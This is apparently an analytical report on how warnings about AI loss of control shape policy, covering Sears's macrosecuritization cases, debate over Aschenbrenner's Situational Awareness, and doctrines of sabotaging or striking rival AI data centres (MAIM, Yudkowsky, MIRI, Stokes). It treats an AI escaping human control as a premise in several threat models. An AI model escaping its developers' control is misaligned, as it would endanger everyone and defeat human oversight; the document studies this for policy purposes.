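The atomic bomb is the clearest illustration. Scientists who had helped create it, such as Leo Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer, later tried and failed to have it controlled. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. GideonF attributes the plan's failure partly to the order of disarmament, since the Americans already had the bomb and the Soviet government would not stop trying to build one until the Americans had given up theirs.

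### What ten cases can show

Ten is a small number, and these ten are not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they cover only six subjects.

Some of the classifications are also open to dispute. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, asks in a tribute, *Nathan Sears* (2023), whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The answer matters because the Convention is the only success among the three cases that Sears studied in depth, and without it he has no detailed success to compare with the failures. Belfield's question might remove one success from the list, but he would also add another, the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which he considers an excellent example of consensus between great powers.

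AI is a doubtful entry for a different reason, which is that Sears judged how governments had responded to the warning before its best-known advocates had given it. He finished before the open letters of 2023 and long before the break-ins of 2026.

The cases also differ in what agreement requires great powers to give up. Non-proliferation required other states to forgo the bomb, which suited the nuclear powers. Prohibition would have required them to give up their own arsenals, and action on global warming threatens the fuels their economies run on. Perhaps macrosecuritization succeeds when great powers have little to lose from it, regardless of appeals to humanity. A government that expects to win the race for advanced AI would not see ending it as a small sacrifice.

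Leaders of great powers that already distrust each other will talk about national survival and also refuse to give up a powerful weapon, so the talk and the refusal would appear together even if the talk had no effect. Sears's first variable, the stability of the distribution of power, is itself a fact about rivalry. He treats such conditions as shaping the national narrative, which then shapes policy. This account is coherent, but the record would look much the same if the narrative were only a by-product of those conditions.

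The dates partly support his argument. Governments agreed on non-proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer during the Cold War, so rivalry between great powers does not rule out agreement. But crediting the humanity narrative with those agreements would require evidence that it influenced the leaders involved. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states instead dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons, and only then negotiated the Convention. The United States gave up its own programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons.

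Other scholars give national securitization a smaller part in explaining the same failures. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears and asks how states come to adopt a technology that could destroy them and then cannot give it up. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, starts with the 1940s disagreement over whether the bomb threatened humanity at all. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely recognized, societies had organized themselves around the weapon, which made it difficult to remove.

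The summary adds a reason why nuclear deterrence has persisted. Deterrence seems to make major wars rarer, but if it ever fails, the war will be far worse. Failure is unlikely in any one year, so each generation enjoys most of the benefit and passes most of the risk on to the next. The author thinks AI might work similarly and borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. If this is right, governments could fail to act on AI even if they did not fear a rival.

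*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* attributes this to the system of sovereign states. It examines the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on the climate from 1987 to 1992. People who demand action on humanity's behalf end up challenging sovereignty, while policymakers who work within the system tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

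Sears therefore provides reasonable evidence that appeals to humanity often fail when a great power would have to give up something it values, but much weaker evidence that different wording would have changed the result.

### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

GideonF's essay *Against Aschenbrenner* applies the thesis to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will determine which states dominate the world and that the United States must reach it before China. GideonF counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's text and 6 of "humanity". Of 7 uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China. Aschenbrenner writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". The scenario that worries him most is that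 China or another adversary steals an AI model just before AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

The counts are crude, since a writer can care about humanity and seldom use the word. The quotations are better evidence, and they show that Aschenbrenner's main referent object is the United States or the "free world" it leads. GideonF accepts that Aschenbrenner isn't a simple nationalist and may well believe that an American victory would be best for everyone, but argues that the policies would be the same either way.

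GideonF's larger charge is that *Situational Awareness* helps create the race it claims only to describe. If superintelligence is as expensive as Aschenbrenner expects, GideonF argues, a government will pay for it only after deciding that national survival depends on it. Persuading officials of this makes the project possible, and once persuaded they will race even if nobody is racing against them. Americans have misjudged a race before, in the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed. Aschenbrenner plans to use an American lead to make AI safe, but GideonF doubts that officials who had built that lead in the name of survival would agree to give up any of it for the sake of caution.

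This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that Aschenbrenner himself started it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was preoccupied with China years before his essay. GideonF concedes that Aschenbrenner's influence outside AI safety circles is uncertain and that an *Economist* article about *Situational Awareness* did not name him. A commission's proposal in the same year for a new Manhattan Project shows that others in Washington thought along similar lines, but it does not show where they got the idea.

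In the comments under the essay, Stephen Clare objected that GideonF treats the matter as a choice between narratives and neglects incentives. Aschenbrenner had rejected a treaty as unstable because, if both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, each would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently, and either could break out of the agreement by racing ahead. GideonF admitted missing that passage, but replied that the instability depends on a particular theory of how states behave. States that mainly want to avoid being dominated might prefer an agreement under which nobody gets superintelligence, and telling them that no agreement can last could itself make agreements fail. Clare, who also found Aschenbrenner too dismissive of cooperation, answered that GideonF still had to show that the national approach was more dangerous on balance. A failed attempt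 at cooperation also has dangers, such as the spread of the technology or a lasting authoritarian order.

Another commenter, Phib, identified a disagreement about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, rather than about narratives. Aschenbrenner believes that researchers could do it within months if they had a lead of a year or two. If he is right, winning the race might protect everybody. But if the problem would take decades or cannot be solved, the winner might only be the first to lose control. Seth Herd's verdict seems the fairest. He was very unsure but thought Aschenbrenner more likely to be right about the best course. He concluded that the essay shows people can take AI seriously without supporting a national race, but does not establish the opposite conclusion.

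### National measures that protect everyone

A government often does not have to choose between protecting its nation and protecting humanity, although much of this argument assumes that it must. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, a study of nuclear policy, describes the two kinds of security as intertwined, because a catastrophe for humanity would also defeat the core purpose of national security, which is survival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examine this relationship for AI, distinguishing positive links between the two levels, where states see the same danger, from negative links, where they see each other as the danger.

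Their positive example is a government that worries about AI helping people make biological weapons. It might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. The government would be acting for its own citizens, but foreigners would be safer too. Their negative example is a state that comes close to building a transformative AI system, which gives its rivals a reason to strike its data centres before it gains an insurmountable advantage.

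A measure meant to protect the nation can also protect humanity. The American government could order AI companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers that a rival would need to copy a trained system, purely to keep them from China, but this would also make them harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how people frame the threat and which measures they choose. They think national securitization could be a first step towards macrosecuritization, since a government can mobilize its own agencies more easily than it can start a multilateral negotiation.

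They take biological weapons as their precedent and argue that the American decision to disarm lowered the absolute risk of attack. The Soviet programme that troubles Belfield makes this less certain, because a rival may exploit restraint rather than copy it. Still, the distinction between positive and negative links is more useful than Sears's contrast for judging a specific policy. An official can ask whether a measure would leave the rival's population safer or more exposed. Sharing a tested method for shutting down an AI system with Beijing would leave China's population safer. A strike is harder to classify, because its defenders could claim that it does both.

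### When the AI sits in another state's data centre

Sears and GideonF both associate humanity with restraint. GideonF observes that people who speak for humanity typically present superintelligence itself as the threatening "Other", where Aschenbrenner presents China. This would remove the foreign enemy from the story if AI had no location. But an advanced AI system runs on chips in particular buildings, and each of those buildings stands on some state's territory. A government could therefore reason as follows:

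1. An AI system beyond human control would endanger everyone.
2. The system most likely to escape is in a data centre in a rival state.
3. The rival's government cannot or will not stop it.
4. Destroying the data centre would therefore protect everyone, the rival's citizens included.

No step in the argument refers to national advantage or hostility towards the rival. The AI is the threat and humanity is the referent object, as they should be in a macrosecuritization, yet the conclusion is still an attack on a foreign country. The argument is incomplete, since the attack would also have to work and not start a worse war, but it shows that an appeal to humanity does not by itself rule out force.

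An appeal to humanity could even make force easier to defend. First, any state could claim to be defending humanity without showing that it is itself in danger, as a claim of self-defense requires. Second, if the alternative is extinction, almost any damage to the rival looks small by comparison. A leader worried only about their own country's position would at least have to weigh the gains of a war against its losses.

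This argument also fits AI better than it fits Sears's environmental cases. The gases that damaged the ozone layer came from factories and appliances in many countries, so air strikes could not have eliminated them. GideonF thinks AI is easier to securitize than climate change partly because there are immediate measures to take and a simpler solution, a moratorium. AI development is concentrated enough to make a moratorium practicable, but that concentration also gives an attacker a short list of targets. GideonF suggests that states that watched each other closely could maintain such an agreement through "an implicit threat of force", which would combine the humanity narrative with the threat of attack.

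The third step is the weakest. If an AI escaped control, the rival's leaders would be among the victims, so a government that believed its own warning should first try to convince them. But in a race, those leaders might suspect that the warning was a trick to slow them down. The attacker's own citizens could not tell from the target of a strike why their government had ordered it. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's example, the attackers fear only the rival's advantage, and they hit the same buildings they would hit to prevent an escape.

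### Whether "humanity" is a cover for power

In 2020 Sears proposed "existential security", a policy framework centred on the survival of humankind. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him with making explicit what other scholars of existential risk had left vague, but they fear that his framework could legitimate "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

They first ask who counts as part of humanity. People who spoke for humanity or civilization in the past excluded others as "savages", and even an inclusive definition can hide large differences in who causes a danger and who suffers from it. States and experts who already have a great deal of power would probably decide what threatens humanity and which measures will save it. Liberal governments, they point out, have long justified wars as protecting human life.

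They also doubt that anyone can apply the language of security to the planet instead of the nation without keeping the habits of thought that came with it. That language developed from about 1940, particularly in the United States, around sovereign states and their enemies. They also object to treating risks as threats, because if every condition that might one day lead to harm justifies emergency measures, the emergency need never end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they think leads to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

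Sears shared some of these doubts. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield recalls, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences between communities. The non-proliferation treaty, one of his successes, also supports the critics, because it reduces a danger to everyone but lets five states keep the weapons that it denies to the rest. The vocabulary is not exclusively Western either. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book on Beijing's security discourse, examines the effects of speech about protecting humanity, civilization or nature in Chinese politics at home and abroad. Two rivals could therefore each claim to be saving humanity from the other's AI.

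But, as with the AI companies' warnings, a claim can serve the speaker's interests and still be true. Giving up the word "humanity" would also leave governments with the language of national security, which doesn't require anyone to consider foreigners. When a leader claims to act for everyone, everyone has grounds to ask whether he accepts the same limits on AI projects in his own country, and whether he showed his evidence to governments that have no stake in the race. He can dismiss both questions as irrelevant if he claims only to protect his own nation.

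Hobson and Corry are therefore most persuasive about who decides. An agreement that binds the strongest states and lets outsiders inspect their laboratories would partly meet their objection. A covert attack could not, because the attacker alone would define the danger, judge the evidence and choose the target, then hide the decision from most of the people it claimed to protect.

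## Preventive doctrines for AI and the part loss of control plays in them

Since 2023, several writers have publicly argued that states should be ready to sabotage or attack somebody else's AI project, or should at least study how to do it. Some expect superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it, while others expect a rival to build it first and dominate everybody else. Both fears can lead to a plan to destroy the same data centres, so readers cannot tell from the plan alone how much the warning about loss of control contributed to it. One way to find out is to ask whether the case for attack would still stand if everybody knew that the rival would keep its AI under control. If it would, the case does not depend on loss of control.

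### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known doctrine comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which gathered the signatures for the 2023 extinction statement. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

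They argue that a state hurrying to build a vastly superior AI endangers every other state whether or not it keeps control of the AI, because with control it could overpower them. Its rivals can therefore decide to stop the project without knowing whether it will keep control.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion article that accompanied the MAIM paper, describes a scenario in which Beijing is about to build a superintelligence that improves itself. The article argues that American security would be in existential danger "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control over what it was building", and that the United States might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. It predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly if the United States were about to build one first.

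This makes MAIM an unusual case of national securitization. Each state protects its own survival and sees its rival as the danger, but "Superintelligence Strategy" attributes the same fear to all of them. It accepts that an American lead would alarm Beijing much as a Chinese lead would alarm Washington.

The sabotage they have in mind ranges from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, although they are more guarded about strikes. They write that "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters" if milder measures fail, in a passage quoted by a reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the paper. In TIME, they advise the American government to expand its capacity for cyberattacks, watch rival AI programmes more closely and make clear that a destabilizing project will provoke retaliation. They would combine this with tighter controls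 on AI chips and more investment in American industry.

The article is aimed at Americans and opens with a new Chinese model that Donald Trump had described as a wake-up call. But deterrence also depends on a foreign audience, which need not consent to the measure but has to believe the threat. A government that adopted MAIM would have to persuade its own legislators that the danger was grave enough to justify sabotage, and persuade its rival that it would be safe if it held back.

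### From a motive for sabotage to deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a description of the world. They argue that rivals have a motive to disrupt a threatening AI project and could do so fairly easily, so MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in".

A government's motive for sabotage can't deter a rival if the government keeps its intentions secret, because the rival will learn of them only when its data centre fails. The rival also has to know which projects would provoke an attack, and to trust that others will leave it alone if it gives those projects up.

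The paper therefore proposes measures to make the situation more stable. Governments would spell out the steps of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also distinguish projects that threaten other states from everyday uses of AI, so that a rival's hospitals and businesses could keep using the technology without fear.

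MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Its proponents write in TIME that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years, and they credit the fear of retaliation with preventing a catastrophic war for decades afterwards. They expect MAIM to become the default whether or not anyone plans for it, and conclude that governments should plan for it. If it works as they hope, no state gains an AI monopoly and none has to carry out its threat of sabotage. It should also make an accident less likely, since a state that expects sabotage has less reason to rush. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a commentary on the paper, lists loss of control as the third of three dangers that MAIM is meant to reduce.

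The nuclear comparison is weakest on what triggers an attack. A nuclear power that never launches its missiles gives nobody cause to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state can provoke an attack by doing research, which its rivals would have to interpret correctly and might not be able to observe. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the doctrine "hyperactive" for a related reason, the constant danger that somebody will act first. The terms used for the threatened attack also make it sound more defensive than it is. The MAIM paper calls it "preventive sabotage", and the magazine article calls it "preemptive sabotage". "Preventive" is usually more accurate, because a state that is still building an AI system may be a long way from harming anyone with it.

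One reader on LessWrong objected that the paper kept presenting outcomes its authors wanted as inevitable, which looked like an attempt at "some kind of self-fulfilling prophecy". GideonF made much the same complaint about Aschenbrenner. The objection has merit. An argument about incentives can show that states would have a motive for sabotage, but it takes more to show that they would act on it despite the risk of war, and more still to show that they should announce it in advance. The objection does not show that the motive is absent, however, and the same reader praised the paper for discussing conventional strikes openly. If governments would consider sabotage anyway, it is probably better that they think about escalation beforehand.

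*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines whether the motive would be as strong as MAIM assumes. It considers what China would do if the United States were approaching superintelligence. Very fast progress might catch China unawares, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Progress over months or years would probably leave China time to notice and respond. However, even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal before its owners realized what was happening. If nuclear deterrence held, a state with superintelligence might become much stronger than its rivals without threatening their survival, and the half of the MAIM premise that concerns a controlled AI would fail.

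### Yudkowsky and an enforced halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), justified the use of force by the danger of extinction. In March 2023, he argued in Time magazine that the six-month pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute was far too little. He expected that if anybody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under conditions like those at the time, everyone on Earth would die. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. If a country outside the agreement went ahead anyway, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

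Yudkowsky knew how dangerous this would be. He thought governments should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. He also asked governments not to present anything as a conflict between national interests. The threat in his article is AI and the referent object is humanity, as in the earlier argument for bombing a foreign data centre on everyone's behalf, but he adds an agreement that comes before the bombing.

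An attack that enforces a treaty differs considerably from a unilateral one. Suppose many governments sign a treaty limiting the size of training runs, inspectors find that one of them has secretly exceeded the limit, and the others disable its data centre. That government had accepted the limit and could have avoided the attack by obeying it, and the governments that attack are bound by the same limit. In a unilateral attack, one government alone decides that a rival's project is too dangerous. The rival has agreed to nothing and has no published limit to stay under. It may also notice that the attacker is training a similar system.

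Yudkowsky's example falls between the two, because his rogue data centre is in a country that never joined the treaty. "Enforcement" is not quite the right word for bombing a state under a treaty it did not sign. Still, the attackers would have given up the same technology themselves, which partly addresses Hobson and Corry's fear that powerful states will present their own interests as humanity's. But it leaves open who gave them the right to impose the ban on an outsider.

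In late 2025, MIRI researchers proposed terms for the agreement, which the United States and China would lead. It would limit the scale of AI training, track the specialized chips that training requires, and include enough verification to work between governments that do not trust each other. Members could take protective action, including sabotage and force, against a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway. The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

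Earlier that year, MIRI researchers compared an international halt with three other responses to advanced AI. The American government might race to build superintelligence in a national project, governments might continue to regulate lightly, or states might hold one another back through sabotage and deterrence. The researchers call the last scenario "Threat of Sabotage", and it closely resembles MAIM. They judged that every option except the halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI, which is about as worried about loss of control as any organisation in the field, therefore does not want to rely on the doctrine that makes most use of sabotage.

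This is partly because they think developers have little understanding of how AI systems work and no robust way to steer them. Sabotage could delay a dangerous system, but it would not help anyone learn to control one, and each government would still have a reason to continue in secret. A halt would also only buy time, but researchers in both countries could use that time openly, and inspectors could check that nobody was using it to race.

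MIRI's proposed agreement and MAIM both depend on a credible threat of force. A state could look up the limit it must stay within to be safe under MIRI's agreement, whereas under MAIM it has to guess which of its projects rivals will regard as a bid for dominance, unless those rivals have told it.

### Stokes's report on stopping China

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes asks how competition between the United States and China would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and now helps to run CNAS's Indo-Pacific research. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting that it will arrive, and calls this approach "informed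 speculation".

Most of his recommendations do not involve force. He wants Washington to keep American technology out of Chinese AI, track how close anyone is to AGI, and create diplomatic channels with its allies and with China. He goes further in recommending that the government prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and that it conduct a "scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

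In press quotations from the report, Stokes says a "laggard state" could intervene by trying to sabotage the leading state's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his description of missile and bomb attacks as the final option, which would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". The strikes he discusses include preventive ones, carried out before China has AGI. He wants the government to consider whether such measures are feasible and whether they might lead to a general war, but he stops short of recommending them.

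At an online event on 3 September he called for the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start preparing by establishing what intelligence would justify such actions. He compared this with how policymakers in an earlier era learned about nuclear weapons and worked backwards from the science to the policy.

This commits nobody to an attack, but it is routine work of the kind Balzacq emphasizes. Once an agency has decided what evidence would justify a strike, its analysts know what to look for. Such an exercise could also make war less likely by showing officials how badly a strike might go. Much would depend on whether the participants were really free to conclude that no option was worth the risk.

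The story became harsher as others retold it. Wilkins wrote in his headline that Stokes thought it was time to "consider" strikes, which is fairly accurate, but his opening described a plan to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, presented the study of an option as a proposal, though the monitor's entries do not represent the OECD's views. TechRadar presented it as an instruction to bomb. In Beijing, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* warned that such ideas might become official policy.

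Wilkins and TechRadar also reported that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, although he makes no such judgement. Wilkins also joined a sentence about bombing to a remark from the event about the intelligence that agencies would need, which made Stokes seem to be urging officials to work out the details of a bombing. The report's published summary does not mention the strikes, so someone who read only the summary could wrongly conclude that journalists had invented them.

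Stokes lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and downstream political effects. But his recommendation on intervention concerns stopping China from developing AGI, and the options the press quotes are for a state that has fallen behind. TechRadar reports that he fears China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough" and use AGI for cyber weapons. This assumes that China would remain in control of its AI, since a weapon it couldn't control would be of little use to it. His case for considering intervention therefore appears to rest mainly on preventing Chinese primacy.

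It is not a strong case for actually attacking, partly because of his own findings. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He also finds that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. A president who accepted both points would have little reason to risk war with a nuclear power over a Chinese training run. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called strikes based on how data centres might be used in the future "the height of recklessness".

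### What happens without loss of control

The four proposals below fall into two groups when the loss-of-control premise goes.

| | Threat | What it would protect | Measure | Audience | Case for attack without loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A rival's bid for dominance, whether or not it keeps control | The survival of each state | A threat of sabotage, possibly extending to strikes | American policymakers and the rival | Stands, but is narrower |
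| Yudkowsky | Superhuman AI, whoever builds it | Humanity | A worldwide ban, enforced by airstrike if necessary | Governments and the public | Collapses |
| MIRI researchers | Superintelligence built before anyone can control it | Humanity | A verified halt, with force against states that defy it | Governments, above all those of the United States and China | Largely collapses |
| Stokes | China developing AGI first | The American position | An exercise to study intervention | American policymakers and security agencies | Unchanged |

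Yudkowsky's argument depends entirely on the premise that developers could not reliably control superhuman AI. If they could, he would have no extinction to prevent and no reason to risk nuclear war over a data centre. MIRI's researchers also worry about terrorists misusing AI, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. These dangers might still justify international limits, but they are a much weaker argument for bombing a country that ignores those limits.

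For MAIM, a little arithmetic makes the result more exact. Let *p* be the probability that the rival loses control of its AI. Let *a* be the probability that this would threaten another state's survival, and *b* the probability that the AI would threaten it if the rival kept control. The total danger to the other state is then

p·a + (1 − p)·b.

The removal test sets *p* to zero, which leaves *b*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat both outcomes as threats to survival, so for them *a* and *b* are both high and *p* hardly matters. If *a* and *b* were both 0.9, the danger would be 0.9 no matter how likely a loss of control was.

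Someone who expects nuclear deterrence to survive superintelligence would choose a lower value for *b*. With *a* still at 0.9 and *b* at 0.2, the danger is 0.27 if the probability of losing control is 0.1 and 0.55 if it is 0.5. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values. They show that the warning adds little for a government that already fears domination but could be decisive for one that doesn't.

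MAIM also changes if the risk of losing control is left out. A rival that can control its AI can share the benefits, accept inspectors, or make promises about how it will use the AI, which have some value because it can keep them. If it may lose control, no promise about use is enough. Without a shared danger, the attacker would also be asking countries outside the race to support a strike that mainly preserved its own position. And although an uncontrolled AI would be just as dangerous wherever it was built, a state that fears only domination has no reason to worry about its own project or those of its close allies.

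Stokes's case for studying intervention would hold without any such changes even if loss of control were impossible. Without that risk, a Chinese AGI would, if anything, be more useful to Beijing and therefore more alarming to Washington.

In these texts, the case for force against a named rival comes mostly from fear of the rival. Yudkowsky and MIRI do base the use of force on loss of control, but they want the same limits to apply to the United States. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that warnings about runaway AI lead to plans for attacking China, since Stokes could plan for intervention without the warning. The evidence is limited because there are only four proposals, all by private authors who command no forces.

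The test also shows only whether an argument needs a premise, and a logically unnecessary premise may still be what persuades people. An allied government that cared little which superpower led in AI might reject sabotage for the sake of American primacy but accept it to prevent human extinction. The test does not show why someone wrote a text, either. Hendrycks's organisation had warned of extinction long before he helped write a doctrine about rival states. He may have thought officials would respond more readily to a threat from China than to one from a machine, as Wæver's theory would suggest, but this is a guess about his motives.

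### Whether any government has adopted such a doctrine

None of these proposals appears to have become official policy, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Stokes recommends an exercise on when to intervene and urges agencies to start working out what intelligence they need, which suggests he believes the American government has not settled these questions. He also observes that for decades the government has not organised itself to gather technological secrets by espionage, which his plan to steal AGI technology would require.

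In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, and to study what adversaries are doing in the field. This mandate does not establish a policy of attacking rivals' AI development, but officials could use the committee to develop one.

In March 2026, while fighting the United States, Iran hit data centres that Amazon runs in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, but it was not trying to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. TechRadar cites the attack as evidence that bombing can neutralize AI systems, but the attack shows only that missiles can interrupt a service. Preventing a country from training a new system is harder, because its engineers would still know how to build one and could try again elsewhere.

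The idea of prevention has become familiar in Washington, though it has no official support. In December 2025, CNAS published an extract from an article that placed "military preemption" at one end of the debate on AGI and a new Manhattan Project at the other (CNAS, 2025). Other defence analysts are looking for ways to avoid that choice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. Meanwhile, CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

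A government could still have a secret plan to sabotage foreign AI projects. The few officials who knew about it would consider it a preventive doctrine, but it would not be MAIM, because a threat cannot deter a rival that has never heard it. The absence of public threats is therefore fairly good evidence that no government has adopted MAIM as a deterrence policy, but much weaker evidence that none is preparing to use sabotage.

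## How belief in a rival's loss of control changes the case for attack

Before carrying out a plan to attack a rival's AI project, a government's leaders would need to believe that the project will probably succeed, that success would be dangerous, and that an attack would remove enough of the danger to justify the risk of war. A warning that the rival will lose control mainly concerns how dangerous success would be, so its effect depends on what the leaders already believe about the project's chances and whether an attack would be worth the risk.

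### When states attack to prevent a future danger

In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states into war. They consider the political consequences of continued progress towards AGI, leaving aside the technical question of whether it is coming. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Both versions conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

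Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, sets out at some length:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well the available preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

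For AI, the first variable depends largely on speed. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that has fallen behind can expect to catch up and loses little by waiting. If AI systems start improving themselves and quickly change the military balance, the same state may think it has one chance to act. How well an attack would work depends on how AI developers build their data centres. If a project relies on a few enormous ones, an attacker has only a few important targets to hit. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres to reduce this vulnerability.

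The most important risk of an attack is general war. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might gamble on force if they believed both that a rival's AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that they could prevent this without starting a war that would destroy them anyway. The second belief is hard to hold when the rival is a nuclear power, which may partly explain why they judge the overall probability of an attack to be low.

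They find the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. These are all beliefs about how powerful AI will be, not about whether it will escape control. Clark concludes that future conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will change everything. He admits that this is awkward for people who try to educate policymakers, because their success may make an attack more tempting.

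Burdette and Demelash also examine three scenarios for preventive war and judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. In that case, a country with AGI would attack one that was about to get it, whereas the usual picture is of a lagging state attacking the leader out of fear. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what AGI can do and might have better means of attack. It might also claim that it has learned to control its AI and that its rival has not. The claim could be sincere, but it would also give a government that wanted to remain the only one with AGI a justification for attacking.

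Loss of control fits the fourth variable badly. Preventive war usually makes sense only against a state that might later use its strength against you, but an AI that no one controls could harm even countries the developer's government wishes well. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make this point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay defending MAIM. They think allies would be gravely concerned if a friendly state handed its AI research over to machines. A warning that a state may lose control of its AI can therefore give more governments a motive to interfere, while giving them less reason to hate that state.

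### A worked example

A simple model shows how these beliefs combine. It is this report's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. The formula in the discussion of MAIM measured only how much danger a rival's AI posed. A leader deciding whether to attack must also consider whether the rival will succeed in building it, how much of the danger an attack would remove, and what the attack would cost. Attack beats doing nothing when

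s × A × [uL + (1 − u)D] > C.

The letters stand for the following:

- **A** is the chance, as the leader sees it, that the rival's project produces superintelligence;
- **u** is the chance that this superintelligence is then uncontrolled;
- **L** is the loss to the leader's country if it is uncontrolled;
- **D** is the loss if the rival controls it;
- **s** is the share of the danger that an attack would remove;
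- **C** is the cost of the attack, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

Suppose the leader puts the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence at 100, the loss from a rival's domination at 40, and the loss from attacking at 10. The leader gives the rival's project a 40% chance of success (A = 0.4) and expects an attack to remove 30% of the danger (s = 0.3). The left side is then 0.12 × (40 + 60u), which exceeds 10 once u passes about 0.72. The leader would not attack if they thought the rival had an even chance of keeping control, but would if they thought the chance was only one in five, so a warning about loss of control could change the decision.

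Now suppose the leader fears domination as much as extinction, so that D is also 100. The chance of losing control, u, then makes no difference, as in the MAIM formula. The left side is always 12, so attack beats inaction. The table gives the left side for four sets of beliefs. Attack is preferable wherever the figure is above 10.

| Beliefs | u = 0 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.6 | u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
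| First values (A = 0.4, D = 40, s = 0.3) | 4.8 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
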